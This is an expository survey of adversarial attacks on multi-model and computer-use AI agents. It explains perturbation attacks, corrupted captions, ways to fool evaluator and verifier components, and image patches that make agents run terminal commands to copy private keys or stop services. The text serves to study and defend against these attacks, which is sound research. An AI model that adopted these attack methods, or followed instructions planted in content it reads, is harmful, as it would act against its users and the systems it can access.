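# Adversarial robustness of AI agents built from several models or acting across several systems

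## Adversarial examples, and what changes when a model can act

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output or one the attacker chose. The alteration, called a perturbation, is often too small for a person to notice. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) illustrates this with a picture of a panda. A classifier, which gives each picture one label from a fixed list, labels the original "panda" but gives a different label to a copy that looks identical to the human eye. For most of its history, research on adversarial examples concerned labels. It now also covers AI agents, which repeatedly observe, choose an action and carry it out through software or a machine, so a wrong output can be a purchase or the movement of a robot's arm.

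The idea of adversarial examples is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces it to theoretical work from 1988 and to attacks in 2004 on the linear classifiers in spam filters. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a label they had chosen beforehand, and they found such a change for every sample they tried. In one demonstration, AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled several altered pictures "ostrich", although it had correctly labelled the originals, which showed other things. The average distortion was about 0.0065 on a scale where 1 is a pixel's full range.

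Random noise does far less harm than changes computed to fool a network. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a network still classified 51% correctly. Changes roughly one-sixteenth as strong, computed for that network, reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large effect if they all push the model's output in the same direction. Consider a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. Suppose it has 150,528 weights, one for each colour value in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, and each weight is either 0.01 or -0.01. Changing every value by 1/255 of its range, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, shifts the sum by about 5.9.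 Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically shift it by about 0.015. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for small, coordinated changes to work on them too. Their "fast gradient sign method" computes which direction of change in each pixel raises the model's error, then moves every pixel one fixed step in that direction. On handwritten digits, with quite a large step, it produced error rates of 99.9% in a simple classifier and 89.4% in a stronger network.

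### The budget and the search

Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make to any one of these values. A budget of 16/255 allows a change of up to 16 steps, about 6% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, describe 16/255 as common practice. It is more a convention than a measured threshold of human vision, and a careful viewer comparing two pictures of clear sky might well notice a difference of 16 steps. The budget does not limit how many pixels change, and normally nearly all of them do.

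An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. A targeted attack needs a particular one, and that is usually what somebody attacking an agent wants. Write x for the original image, δ for the perturbation and t for the output the attacker is after. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{\delta}\; p(t \mid x+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i|\le\epsilon\ \text{ for every entry } i,$$

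that is, to find the permitted change that makes the model most likely to produce t.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, which repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. The attacker computes the gradient, a list of numbers showing how the probability of t would respond to a small change in each pixel. Every pixel moves a short distance α in the helpful direction. Any pixel that has now strayed beyond the budget goes back to its limit (this is the "projection"), and the cycle starts again:

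$$\delta \leftarrow \operatorname{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\bigl(\delta+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_\delta \log p(t\mid x+\delta))\bigr).$$

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) ran untargeted projected gradient descent from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar levels of error. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This gave defenders a reason to trust the method for both testing and training their models. In training, the attack searches for the worst permitted version of each image, and the model is then adjusted to classify that version correctly. Their best networks kept an accuracy of more than 89% on handwritten digits under the strongest attacks they tried, but only 46% on CIFAR10, a set of small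 colour photographs. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still treats projected gradient descent as the standard benchmark attack, in its case for models that take in both images and text.

### What the attacker knows and controls

Computing a gradient requires the model's parameters. An attack that uses them is called white-box, and one that doesn't is called black-box. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that white-box access is a very strong assumption. Researchers assume it mainly to learn how a system performs in the worst case.

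A black-box attacker can query the model many times and infer from its answers which changes help. The attacker can also prepare the image on a surrogate, an accessible model that stands in for the target, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it works on the target too. Szegedy and colleagues had already seen uneven transfer between small digit classifiers. The second network's error on images prepared for the first ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) applied the surrogate method to commercial classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google.

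Adversarial images still transfer unevenly between models. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, images made with a plain iterative attack fooled the network they were prepared on in 99.6% of cases, an older network, VGG-16, in 36.5%, and ViT, a model with a quite different design, in 7.5%. One of the stronger recent methods raised the last two figures to 84.6% and 46.3%. All of these attacks were untargeted, meaning that any wrong label counted as a success.

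An adversarial patch is a visible, bounded region of an image, optimised to mislead a model wherever it appears in view, with no need to be subtle. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed such patches, placed them in ordinary scenes and photographed them, and the classifiers output the attacker's label whatever else was in the picture. But in NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models*, a patch optimised for one fixed image needed pixel-perfect placement and would probably fail as a real sticker. A patch's robustness depends largely on whether the attacker prepares it for a range of positions and lighting or for a single view. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes judging a deployed patch by the whole range of distances, angles and camera positions over which it keeps working.

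Defences against adversarial examples have a poor record. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested thirteen defences from leading conferences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they target. Nearly all of the original papers had already reported adaptive tests, but Tramèr and colleagues got past all thirteen defences, usually with a simpler attack than the defenders had tried, and reduced most of them to the accuracy of an undefended model. They concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated, because each defence needs an attack fitted to it. Testing an agent's defence only against attacks that predate it therefore gives little evidence that the defence works.

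### From a label to an action

An agent works in a loop. It receives an observation, such as a screenshot, a camera image or the text of a web page. One or more models compute an output from it, a step called inference. A parser, usually ordinary software, turns that output into a command, such as a click at given coordinates, and a browser or a motor carries out the command. This changes the world slightly, and the agent observes again.

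Many current agents use a vision-language model, which takes images and text and produces text, for the inference step. NVIDIA demonstrated the classic attack on one such model, PaliGemma 2. Given a picture of a red traffic light and a fixed question about whether to stop or go, the model answered "stop". A white-box perturbation of the picture changed the answer to "go", with the question untouched. The same procedure could also produce "eject", a word that the designer of a driving system might never have planned for. Unlike a classifier, which picks from a fixed list, a vision-language model can output anything in its vocabulary, and the software that receives the answer determines what happens next.

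The first experiments on agents used much simpler systems. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) attacked programs that play Atari video games. Each program was a policy, a network that takes the last few screen images and chooses a joystick move. It had learned by reinforcement learning, which favours actions that lead to a higher score. Huang and colleagues treated the policy as a classifier whose "correct label" was the move it would have made without the attack, and applied the fast gradient sign method to each frame.

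In Pong, a two-player game of bat and ball, the policy chose a good move on the original frame but a bad one on the altered frame, so it missed the ball and lost the point. Another version of the attack, which could change a few pixels by a lot, in effect drew a fake ball below the real one. Across four games and three training methods, changing each pixel by at most 0.001 of the brightness range often cut the score by half or more. That is about a quarter of one step on the 0-to-255 scale, so saving the frame as an ordinary image would erase the change. The result is striking evidence of fragility but a less convincing example of a realistic attack, because the attacker had to alter the numbers between the screen and the network. Larger perturbations computed on a different policy for the same game also lowered scores in most games, though less than white-box ones did. *Delving into adversarial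 attacks on deep policies* (2017), independent work from the same months, also found a Pong policy easy to fool.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that attacking every frame alike ignores the fact that an agent's action changes the state of the game, and therefore its next observation. In a bat-and-ball game, a wrong move does no harm while the ball is far from the bat, but loses the point when the ball is about to arrive. Lin and colleagues attacked only when the policy's probabilities strongly favoured one move, a sign that the move mattered. In five games, this did as much damage as attacking every frame while altering about a quarter as many frames.

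Their other attack was designed to steer the agent into a situation of the attacker's choice. A second network predicted how the game would unfold under different moves, and a planning algorithm picked a sequence of moves leading to that situation. A new perturbation at each step then induced the next move in the plan. The agents reached the chosen situation more than 70% of the time. An attack on a single label has no equivalent, because a classifier's mistake does not affect the next picture it receives.

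These experiments still let the attacker control the entire screen, which someone attacking a deployed agent can rarely do. NVIDIA's example is a banner advertisement, which fills only part of the screenshot that a computer-use agent receives. *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (Wu, Shah and colleagues, 2024) assumes the attacker is an ordinary seller on a shopping site. The seller can alter one product picture, under 5% of the pixels the agent receives, but cannot control the user's request, the site's layout or other sellers' listings.

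The effect must then survive the rest of the agent. Wu and colleagues represent agents as graphs of connected components. The effect of a perturbed image may have to pass through a captioner that describes the image in words, a policy model that proposes an action, and an evaluator that checks the outcome. Any of these may lose or override the attacker's message, and an output has no effect if the parser cannot turn it into a command. Because the agent runs in a loop, an early error can carry into later steps, but the agent can also get a second look.

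Finally, an attack on an agent succeeds when it brings about an event in the world. Lin and colleagues measured how much reward the agent lost or whether it reached a chosen state. Wu and colleagues wrote scripts that check the website at the end of a run, and sometimes the agent's reply, for the attacker's goal, such as a certain item being in the cart. An attack success rate, the share of attacked trials in which the attacker's goal is met, therefore means little unless the reader knows where in the agent's loop it was measured, since a model could output the attacker's words in nine trials out of ten while the purchase goes through in only two.

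### Three meanings of "several"

People call an agent "compound" or "multi-system" for different reasons, which matter for security. One is that the agent contains several networks, like the captioner and policy model just described. The security question is then whether an error in one network passes through the others.

An agent may also act on several outside systems, such as a mailbox, a shop and a file store, even if it runs on a single model. The danger comes from its permissions, because content from one system can lead it to misuse its access to another. Several agents may also exchange messages, so that the output of one becomes an observation for the next. An attacker who manipulates one agent may then influence the others without direct access to them.

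Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, also separates these, with layers for the underlying model, tools and coordination between agents. Chu argues that a safeguard at one layer cannot detect an attack confined to another. For instance, a filter on a model's input images would not catch a malicious tool whose description contains hidden instructions. The argument applies less clearly to a perturbed image whose effects run through several layers, since a later check might catch the resulting action. Real products often combine all three arrangements.

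### Perturbation and prompt injection

Prompt injection is another attack on agents, and it is easily confused with adversarial examples. The attacker plants instructions in content that an agent reads, such as a product description or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Vassilev and colleagues explain that this works because generative models receive data and instructions through the same channel. The attacker doesn't need a gradient, only a sentence that the model will follow, and a person who read that sentence could usually tell what it was for. An adversarial perturbation has no meaning that a person could read, because it exploits the numerical response of a particular network or of similar networks. To a person, the altered picture looks ordinary. Wu and colleagues consider altered images the harder threat because they are difficult to spot and the seller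 can plausibly deny having done anything.

The defenses differ too. Training a vision model on perturbed images doesn't protect against a plainly written command in an email, and a filter for suspicious sentences won't detect a perturbed photograph. The research communities have also been fairly separate. Chu's survey, for example, covers injection at length but explicitly excludes classical attacks on vision models.

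But adversarial perturbation and prompt injection overlap. Vassilev and colleagues describe Neural Exec, which uses optimisation to find strings that trigger an injected instruction, much as other attacks use it to find changes to pixels. A perturbed picture can also make a captioner write a sentence that the policy model then takes as an instruction, so the attack is a perturbation at the captioner and in effect a prompt injection at the policy model. Filtering the website's text would miss this attack, because the sentence does not exist until the captioner writes it. Limits on what the agent may do, such as a rule that a person must approve every payment, apply whether pixels or words misled the model.

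## A shopping agent built from several models, attacked through one product image

Wu and colleagues measured several weak points in web agents, including a captioner that turns a perturbed picture into an instruction. They tracked how often one altered product picture changes an agent's final action, and how that rate changes when designers add a model to check or guide the agent's work.

The study used GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro as policy models, all of which have since been replaced by newer models. According to a user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, GPT-4V was shut down in December 2024. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the version of GPT-4o in the study, and OpenAI plans to withdraw the remaining versions in January 2027. The success rates therefore describe 2024 systems, and a current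 model might do much better or worse on the same images. The method for tracing an attack from one component to the next does not depend on those models.

### The tasks and the attacker

Wu and colleagues ran the experiments in VisualWebArena, a test environment for web agents with a classifieds site, a discussion forum and a shop. They wrote a set of 200 adversarial tasks by hand, called VWA-Adv. Each task pairs a user's request with an attacker's conflicting goal. In one example, the user wants the latest white headphones in the cart, and a seller wants the agent to first post a favourable comment on the seller's own product.

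Some of the attacker's goals are to make the agent get a product's colour, price or number of reviews wrong. Others are to make it take a particular action, such as adding an item to the cart, upvoting a post or passing over a product the user would have wanted. Depending on the goal, the checking script looks at the address of the final page, the contents of the cart, the text the agent submitted or the agent's reply to the user. GPT-4 judges whether submitted text is close enough to the target. An attack can therefore count as successful when the agent only tells the user something false and takes no action on the site.

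The attacker may alter one image of their own within a budget of 16/256, almost the same as the usual 16/255. In separate trials, the attacker instead adds one piece of text to their listing.

Two design choices affect how to read the results. Wu and colleagues kept only tasks that the best existing agent could complete when not under attack, since testing an agent that would fail anyway shows little about the attack. They also started each run on the page where the altered image or text appears. The success rates therefore apply to an agent that has already reached the attacker's listing, not to a random shopping trip, where a real seller would first have to get the listing in front of an agent.

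### Measuring an attack between components

Wu and colleagues draw agents as graphs, in which an arrow from one component to another means that the second reads the first one's output. The simplest agent has only a policy model. Adding a captioner puts a step between the page's images and that model.

They then put a number on each arrow. Take a single output c, for instance one caption. Its adversarial influence, AdvIn(c), is the highest attack success rate that could follow from it if the attacker interfered with nothing further along. A caption scores 1 if a policy model that followed it perfectly would achieve the attacker's goal, and 0 if not. An action scores 1 if it leads to that goal. The weight of an arrow e is the average of these scores,

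$$\lambda(e)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_e}\bigl[\mathrm{AdvIn}(c)\bigr],$$

where p_e is the distribution of outputs that pass along the arrow once the attacker has done whatever is possible upstream. In words, λ is the expected worst-case damage that this one intermediate output can carry. If the website always responds to an action in the same way, every score is 0 or 1, and λ is simply the share of runs in which the output is harmful.

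Suppose 80% of captions contain an instruction to pursue the attacker's goal, and the policy model follows such an instruction half the time. The arrow from the captioner to the policy model has a weight of 0.8, because a different policy model might follow every such instruction. The arrow leaving the policy model has a weight of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, because only 40% of the actions can lead to the attacker's goal, whatever happens next. The drop from 0.8 to 0.4 is the policy model's contribution to the agent's robustness.

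An arrow's weight depends only on what lies upstream of it, so someone who replaces the policy model can keep the old caption measurement and measure only the new model's actions. Runs in which an arrow carries nothing count as zero. For example, if an agent makes a second attempt only when the first fails a check, and 40% of first attempts pass, no arrow leading into the second attempt can weigh more than 0.6.

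### From the caption to the action

Designers add captioners because they improve an agent's ordinary performance. But a captioner often runs on the user's side rather than on a model provider's server, so it is likely to be an openly available model whose parameters the attacker can download. That makes a white-box attack possible. The objective is the same as in any targeted attack, except that the target is a whole text instead of a label.

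The attack corrupted 92% of the captions. With GPT-4o as the policy model, it achieved the attacker's goal in 31% of trials, so about a third of the corrupted captions (31 out of 92) got past the policy model. Testing only the final outcome would have hidden how often the captioner failed. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) later adapted the attack to several agents in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. They counted only the intended clicks that the browser executed and found success rates between 8.9% and 15.6%.

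The policy model may not have resisted every attack described as "blocked". Posting a comment takes several correct steps, and an agent could try to obey the caption but get one of them wrong. Across models and settings, Wu and colleagues found that agents with higher success rates on ordinary tasks also tended to have higher attack success rates. One plausible reason is that a more competent agent is also better at carrying out the attacker's goal.

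GPT-4o was an exception to this pattern, since it performed well on ordinary tasks and comparatively few attacks succeeded. The same captioner attack succeeded in 67% of trials when GPT-4V was the policy model, more than twice the rate for GPT-4o. Wu and colleagues guess that the rate was lower for GPT-4o because OpenAI had trained it to rank instructions by their source, so that a user's request outranks text on a page. They did not test this, and the two models differ in other ways.

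For comparison, attacks that planted text directly in a listing succeeded in 40% of trials with GPT-4o, even though every user request in the set required looking at the screenshot. With white-box access to the captioner, an attacker who could change only pixels therefore achieved most of the success rate of one who could write text on the page.

Wu and colleagues also tested agents in which the attacker had no white-box access to any component. They prepared the images on surrogates, openly available models that match pictures with text. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, the attack corrupted 38% of them and succeeded in 19% of trials. It succeeded in 10% of trials when GPT-4o saw only the screenshot, without captions.

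GPT-4o acted on half of the corrupted captions it had written itself but on only a third of those from the white-box captioner. The content of the captions may explain some of the difference. The surrogate attack mostly aimed for short, ordinary descriptions, such as a phone in a different colour. These look less suspicious than many of the white-box captioner's corrupted captions, which were long commands that no accurate caption would contain.

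To find out why the screenshot-only agent did better, Wu and colleagues placed four pictures on a blank background, one of them altered, and asked the model to pick the one that matched the attacker's description. When the picture was 128 pixels wide in a 2,048-pixel screenshot, the attack worked 29% of the time, or 13% if the input also included text describing the original pictures. When the picture was 256 pixels wide in a 512-pixel screenshot, the attack worked 55% of the time without the text and 38% with it. The attack is therefore more likely to work when the altered picture takes up more of the screenshot and no accurate text contradicts it. Wu and colleagues suggest that mobile apps may be more vulnerable for this reason. On a shopping site, the text next to a product picture usually comes from the same seller, who could leave out anything that contradicts the altered picture. Wu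 and colleagues did not test an attacker who controls both the picture and the text.

### What an added component changes

An agent can use extra computation to check its work. Wu and colleagues examined two designs that do this, both built on GPT-4o with the white-box captioner. The attack success rate for that combination was 31%.

The first design adds an evaluator. Once the policy model judges the task finished, the evaluator reads the record of the whole attempt and decides whether the agent has met the user's request. If not, the evaluator writes a "reflection" on what went wrong, which the policy model reads before trying again. The experiments allowed two attempts.

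The second design is tree search. At each step the policy model proposes several actions, a value function scores how promising each one is, and the search algorithm uses the scores to choose one. The agent in the study considered three candidates and looked one step ahead.

In each design, Wu and colleagues controlled which components the attack reached by giving a component either an honest or a corrupted caption. The table shows the attack success rates, with the relative change from 31% in parentheses.

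| Components that read corrupted captions | Agent with evaluator | Agent with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Policy model only | 25% (−19%) | 26% (−16%) |
| Policy model and added component | 36% (+16%) | 38% (+23%) |
| Added component only | 8% | 8% |

Wu and colleagues report the two increases as 15% and 20% in their abstract. In their introduction, they report a 20% increase for the evaluator alone and a 23% reduction, although the rates imply a 19% reduction. The direction of each change is the same in every version.

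The arrow weights show how an evaluator can have opposite effects. Out of every 100 runs, the attack hijacked the first attempt in 31. An evaluator with honest captions accepted 18 of these and rejected 13, but it also rejected 14 attempts that the attack had not hijacked. Of the 27 second attempts that followed, 7 served the attacker, so the attack succeeded in 25 runs in total.

An evaluator with corrupted captions accepted 21 of the 31 hijacked attempts and rejected 20 that were not hijacked. In 6 runs, it wrote a reflection that directed the policy model toward the attacker's goal. The rejections led to 30 second attempts, of which 15 served the attacker, bringing the total to 36. Most of the increase from 25 to 36 came from these second attempts. The evaluator approved slightly more hijacked attempts, but its larger effect was to send the agent back to the attacker's page after attempts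 that had not been hijacked.

Even with honest captions, the evaluator approved more than half of the hijacked attempts. It checked whether the agent had met the user's request, which an agent can still do after posting a seller's comment, by putting the right headphones in the cart. Also checking for actions the user did not request might catch more of these cases, but Wu and colleagues did not try this.

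Tree search fails in a similar way. A value function with uncorrupted captions tends to score the user's goal higher, so it filters out some of the harmful proposals. With corrupted captions, it favours them. Corrupting the value function's captions can do harm even when the policy model receives only uncorrupted ones, because the search also considers actions to which the policy model assigns low probability. If one of these suits the attacker, a corrupted score can promote it, which accounts for the 8% in the last row. The evaluator's 8% came from its reflections, because it rejected some good attempts and gave the policy model advice that led to the attacker's goal.

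These differences are fairly small. An increase from 31% to 36% is ten tasks out of 200, and a rate near 31% measured on 200 tasks has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Using the same tasks for every design removes some of this noise. In both designs, the rate is also lower when the added component reads honest captions and higher when it does not. This shared pattern is therefore more credible than the size of any single change.

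It may also be hard to give the evaluator accurate captions. The evaluator has to process the same page as the policy model, and if both rely on one captioner, the seller can corrupt both with a single altered picture. To avoid this, the evaluator needs another way to determine what the picture shows.

Later designers have treated the checking model as a target too. *ActGuard* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, has a verifier that examines suspicious passages and decides whether to remove them from what the agent reads. Its tests include an attacker who knows about the verifier and adds a sentence telling it to classify the passage as harmless. The verifier receives that sentence as part of the material it examines, separate from its own instructions.

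### Defences, and checks that compare image with text

Wu and colleagues tried several defences on the agent with GPT-4o and the white-box captioner. The simplest was instructing the policy model to ignore commands found on the page and to trust the picture wherever picture and text disagreed. This did not improve robustness, and neither did a stricter version that instructed the model to stop at once if it detected a conflict or a planted command.

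They then had GPT-4o paraphrase all untrusted text before the policy model read it, hoping that rewording would break phrases chosen for their effect on the model. The attack success rate fell from 31% to 27.5%, a difference of seven tasks. The small gain is not surprising, since a faithful paraphrase preserves any command in the text.

The third defence was a consistency check. GPT-4o captioned each image on the page separately, and its caption replaced the captioner's text if the two disagreed. This reduced attack success almost to zero. But on the 70% of pages in the study that had more than ten images, the check needs more than ten extra model calls.

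The near-zero result also holds only for an attacker who still targets the old captioner. Since GPT-4o's caption is now used whenever the two captions disagree, an attacker who knows about the check will target GPT-4o instead. Wu and colleagues had already found that images prepared on surrogates corrupted 38% of GPT-4o's captions, so they bound the success rate against an adaptive attacker at 38%. This is higher than the 31% for the undefended agent, so the bound alone does not establish that the check helps against such an attacker. The actual rate would probably be lower, because the surrogate attack succeeded in only 19% of trials against the self-captioning agent, which depends on the same captions. But the 38% comes from one particular attack, and a stronger one would raise it.

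An agent could also stop whenever the two captions disagree. The attacker would then have to make two different models give compatible false descriptions of the same picture. But captions can also disagree when there is no attack, and those stops would interrupt ordinary work.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes two newer checks for agents that operate a computer. In one, a second vision-language model receives the screenshot and the first model's output and looks for mismatches, such as a "Login" button that is really part of an advertisement. The second model typically comes from a different company, because a picture optimised against the first model is less likely to fool both. This is reasonable, but the protection is only partial. In the surrogate results, images prepared on freely available models misled GPT-4o when it wrote captions more than a third of the time.

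The other check compares the first model's findings with the page's DOM, the structured description of the page that the browser builds from its code. The DOM may mark a region as an advertisement even when the screenshot doesn't show that it is one. The check works only if the attacker cannot write to the DOM. A seller who can upload only a picture cannot change it, but *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* shows that an attacker who controls certain interactive banner advertisements can rewrite the DOM and get past the check.

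Checking descriptions also does little against an attack that needs no false description. Han and colleagues optimised product images so that the agent would choose the attacker's listing from several candidates. A consistency check that captioned the images independently reduced the attack's success rate only from 91.9% to 90.5%. With the check, the agents also got only 92.5% of ordinary tasks right, although Han and colleagues had selected tasks that the agents always completed without it.

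### Whether more computation lowers robustness

Wu and colleagues conclude from the results for evaluators and tree search that using more computation when an agent runs, which normally improves its work, can make it less robust. Their claim is about the worst case, in which the attack also reaches the added component. The same additions help when the attack does not reach them, as their figures of 25% and 26% show.

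Other experiments found that more computation usually makes models harder to attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let OpenAI's reasoning models o1-preview and o1-mini think for longer before answering, without training them against the attacks. In one test, a model had to answer a question from a web page where the attacker had inserted instructions to output a particular word. With enough reasoning, the attack success rate fell to zero in most settings. In another test, people trying to make o1-preview break its content rules needed 11.0 attempts on average at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest.

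Longer reasoning helped little, however, where the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could reword a forbidden request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule. Zaremba and colleagues also devised an attack that makes a model reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

The two sets of results concern different kinds of computation. Zaremba and colleagues gave one model more time with the same input, while Wu and colleagues added components that each read the page, which gave the attacker more targets. The web-page test also presented both the user's question and the planted instructions in plain text, so careful reading could separate them. A policy model given a corrupted caption can still compare it with the screenshot, but what the picture actually shows may be hard to make out.

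Reasoning helps less against perturbed images than against planted text. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 with vision on images that other researchers had perturbed to mislead Google's Bard, within a budget of 16/255. More reasoning improved its accuracy, but McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) point out in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that the gain was small, with the attack success rate falling from 46% to 39% and then levelling off. Their explanation is that reasoning can enforce an instruction such as "ignore small alterations" only if the model still represents the altered image well enough to follow instructions about it.

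McDonald and colleagues tested this on three related vision-language models with different amounts of training on perturbed images. A white-box attacker tried to make each model repeat a rude sentence written in a picture, with and without an instruction to ignore text in the image. The researchers recorded the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to produce the sentence. After 100 steps of the attack, the instruction raised the loss from 13.5 to 21.2 in the model with the most training on perturbed images. In the model with none, it lowered the loss from 6.4 to 2.9, making the attack easier. Each figure is an average of only two runs. In another experiment, a larger reasoning model, InternVL 3.5, gained little robustness from longer reasoning. Longer reasoning helped considerably after the researchers used perturbed images to retrain the part of the model that processes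 images.

A different team, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), found in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* that whether longer reasoning helps a model resist planted instructions depends on whether the intermediate steps matter to the attacker. In its final answers, the open model QwQ-32B ignored such instructions about 35% of the time when its reasoning was limited to 100 tokens (words or parts of words) and about 75% of the time when the limit was 16,000. But the trend reversed when they checked the reasoning itself for malicious content. For another open model, R1-Qwen-14B, the share of reasoning without such content fell from about 90% to under 20% over the same range.

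Their explanation is a short probability argument. If every token carries at least some small chance p of being harmful, given everything before it, then the chance of at least one harmful token among L is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L.$$

With p at one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and about 80% for 16,000. For a chatbot that hides its reasoning, a bad intermediate step may not matter if the final answer is sound. But Wu, Xiang and colleagues note that many newer models call tools while they reason, and a tool call takes effect when the model makes it. An agent could therefore order the wrong item halfway through its reasoning, before it recognises the trick.

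## From altered pixels to executed actions in browser and computer-use agents

Wu and colleagues measured attacks at the end of an agent's run and at a few earlier points, such as the caption. Later studies examined what happens to an attack between the screenshot and the click.

Han and colleagues divide the path from screenshot to action into four stages. First, the agent takes a screenshot and lists the candidate page elements it could act on, each with a label such as "A" or "21". Second, the model receives the screenshot, the list and the user's request, and writes a free-form answer. For example, it might write that the user wants a carpet and then recommend clicking on element A. Third, a parser extracts the command and discards the explanation. Fourth, the software looks up which element has the label A on this page and clicks on it.

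An attack can fail at any of these stages. Resizing or compression may destroy the perturbation before the model receives it, or the picture may appear in a position and beside other candidates that the attacker did not expect. The model may still choose the right candidate. If it does write the attacker's command, the parser may reject it because of a formatting error. Even a valid command fails if its label now belongs to a different element or if a login page blocks the next step.

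### Getting through the screenshot

A web page's colours change slightly in a screenshot because the computer adjusts them to the monitor's colour profile, a file that describes how that type of monitor displays colour. Wang, Bloch and colleagues (2025), who introduced the attack *EnvInjection* (later renamed WebInject), found that perturbations optimised directly on screenshots stop working after this adjustment. When they added these perturbations to the page itself, none of five open models ever produced the intended action. The adjustment has no usable gradient, so they trained a neural network to imitate it and computed gradients through that network, which raised the success rate to about 97%.

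A trial counted as successful if the model wrote exactly the action the attacker wanted, usually a click at a randomly chosen point, so the 97% measures the model's output, not what a browser did. The attacker also has to control the page's source code. Someone with that much control could mislead a visitor in many other ways, and the main advantage of a perturbation is that people looking at the page notice nothing odd.

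Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *MIP against Agent*, let the attacker alter only one region of the screen, a "malicious image patch" covering about a seventh of it. The patch could be part of a desktop background or a picture in a social media post. The agents in the study operated Windows using a screen parser, a program that draws numbered boxes around the buttons, text and pictures it finds and describes them in words. The parser has no usable gradient either, and a box drawn across the patch would cover some of the altered pixels. The researchers therefore chose regions without boxes and checked regularly whether the perturbation caused new boxes to appear, which it never did.

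The attacker optimised the patches to make the model write a short program, which the agent's software would run immediately. One program opened a pornographic website and the other overloaded the computer. A patch optimised for a single request and a single screenshot always worked on that pair and often worked with other requests, but it never worked on a different screenshot. Patches optimised on 12 requests and 12 screenshots at once succeeded every time, even with new requests and new screenshots, when the model always chose its most likely next token.

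Changing the agent's components had a larger effect. With a different screen parser, the success rate was between 40% and 98%, depending on the patch. A patch prepared on three models from the Llama 3.2 family failed on a fourth model from the same family. Aichberger and colleagues counted a success when the model reproduced the whole program word for word, so these rates, too, describe the model's output.

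### From the model's text to a changed machine

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, traced the attack through to its effect on the machine's state. They placed altered image patches on two web pages, one modelled on a software project's page and the other on a technical blog. Agents visited these pages while doing harmless tasks, such as writing a work log. The patches were meant to make the agents run a terminal command that would, for example, copy a private key, change a configuration file or stop a service. Combining fifteen such goals, two pages and four harmless tasks gave 120 cases for each of five small open models, or 600 in total.

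Liu and colleagues measured success at three points, checking whether the model's output contained the target text, whether the parser recognised the target action, and whether the machine had changed at the end.

| Model | Target text appeared | Target action parsed | Machine changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
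| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All 600 cases | 84.5% | 47.0% | 20.3% |

UI-TARS produced the attacker's text every time, so a test of model output would rank it as the most vulnerable of the five models, but the attack never changed the machine UI-TARS was running on. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successful attacks, which raises the overall success rate to 20.3%. The rate for the other four models together is 11.5%.

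The first column is not strictly comparable with the other two, because Liu and colleagues measured it offline on stored images and the others while agents were visiting live pages. The drop from 84.5% to 47.0% is therefore not due only to commands that the parser rejected. Some perturbations were probably too damaged to work by the time the model received them, because browsers crop, compress and rearrange what they display.

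The records of the failed attacks show that these small agents also made ordinary mistakes. Aguvis often wrote explanations or incomplete commands that the parser could not use, and EvoCUA tended to keep inspecting the page without acting. Some agents produced a valid command but typed it into the wrong window or carried out the steps in the wrong order. These mistakes are not safeguards, and a more reliable agent might make fewer of them. That would fit Wu and colleagues' finding that agents that did better on ordinary tasks also tended to be easier to attack.

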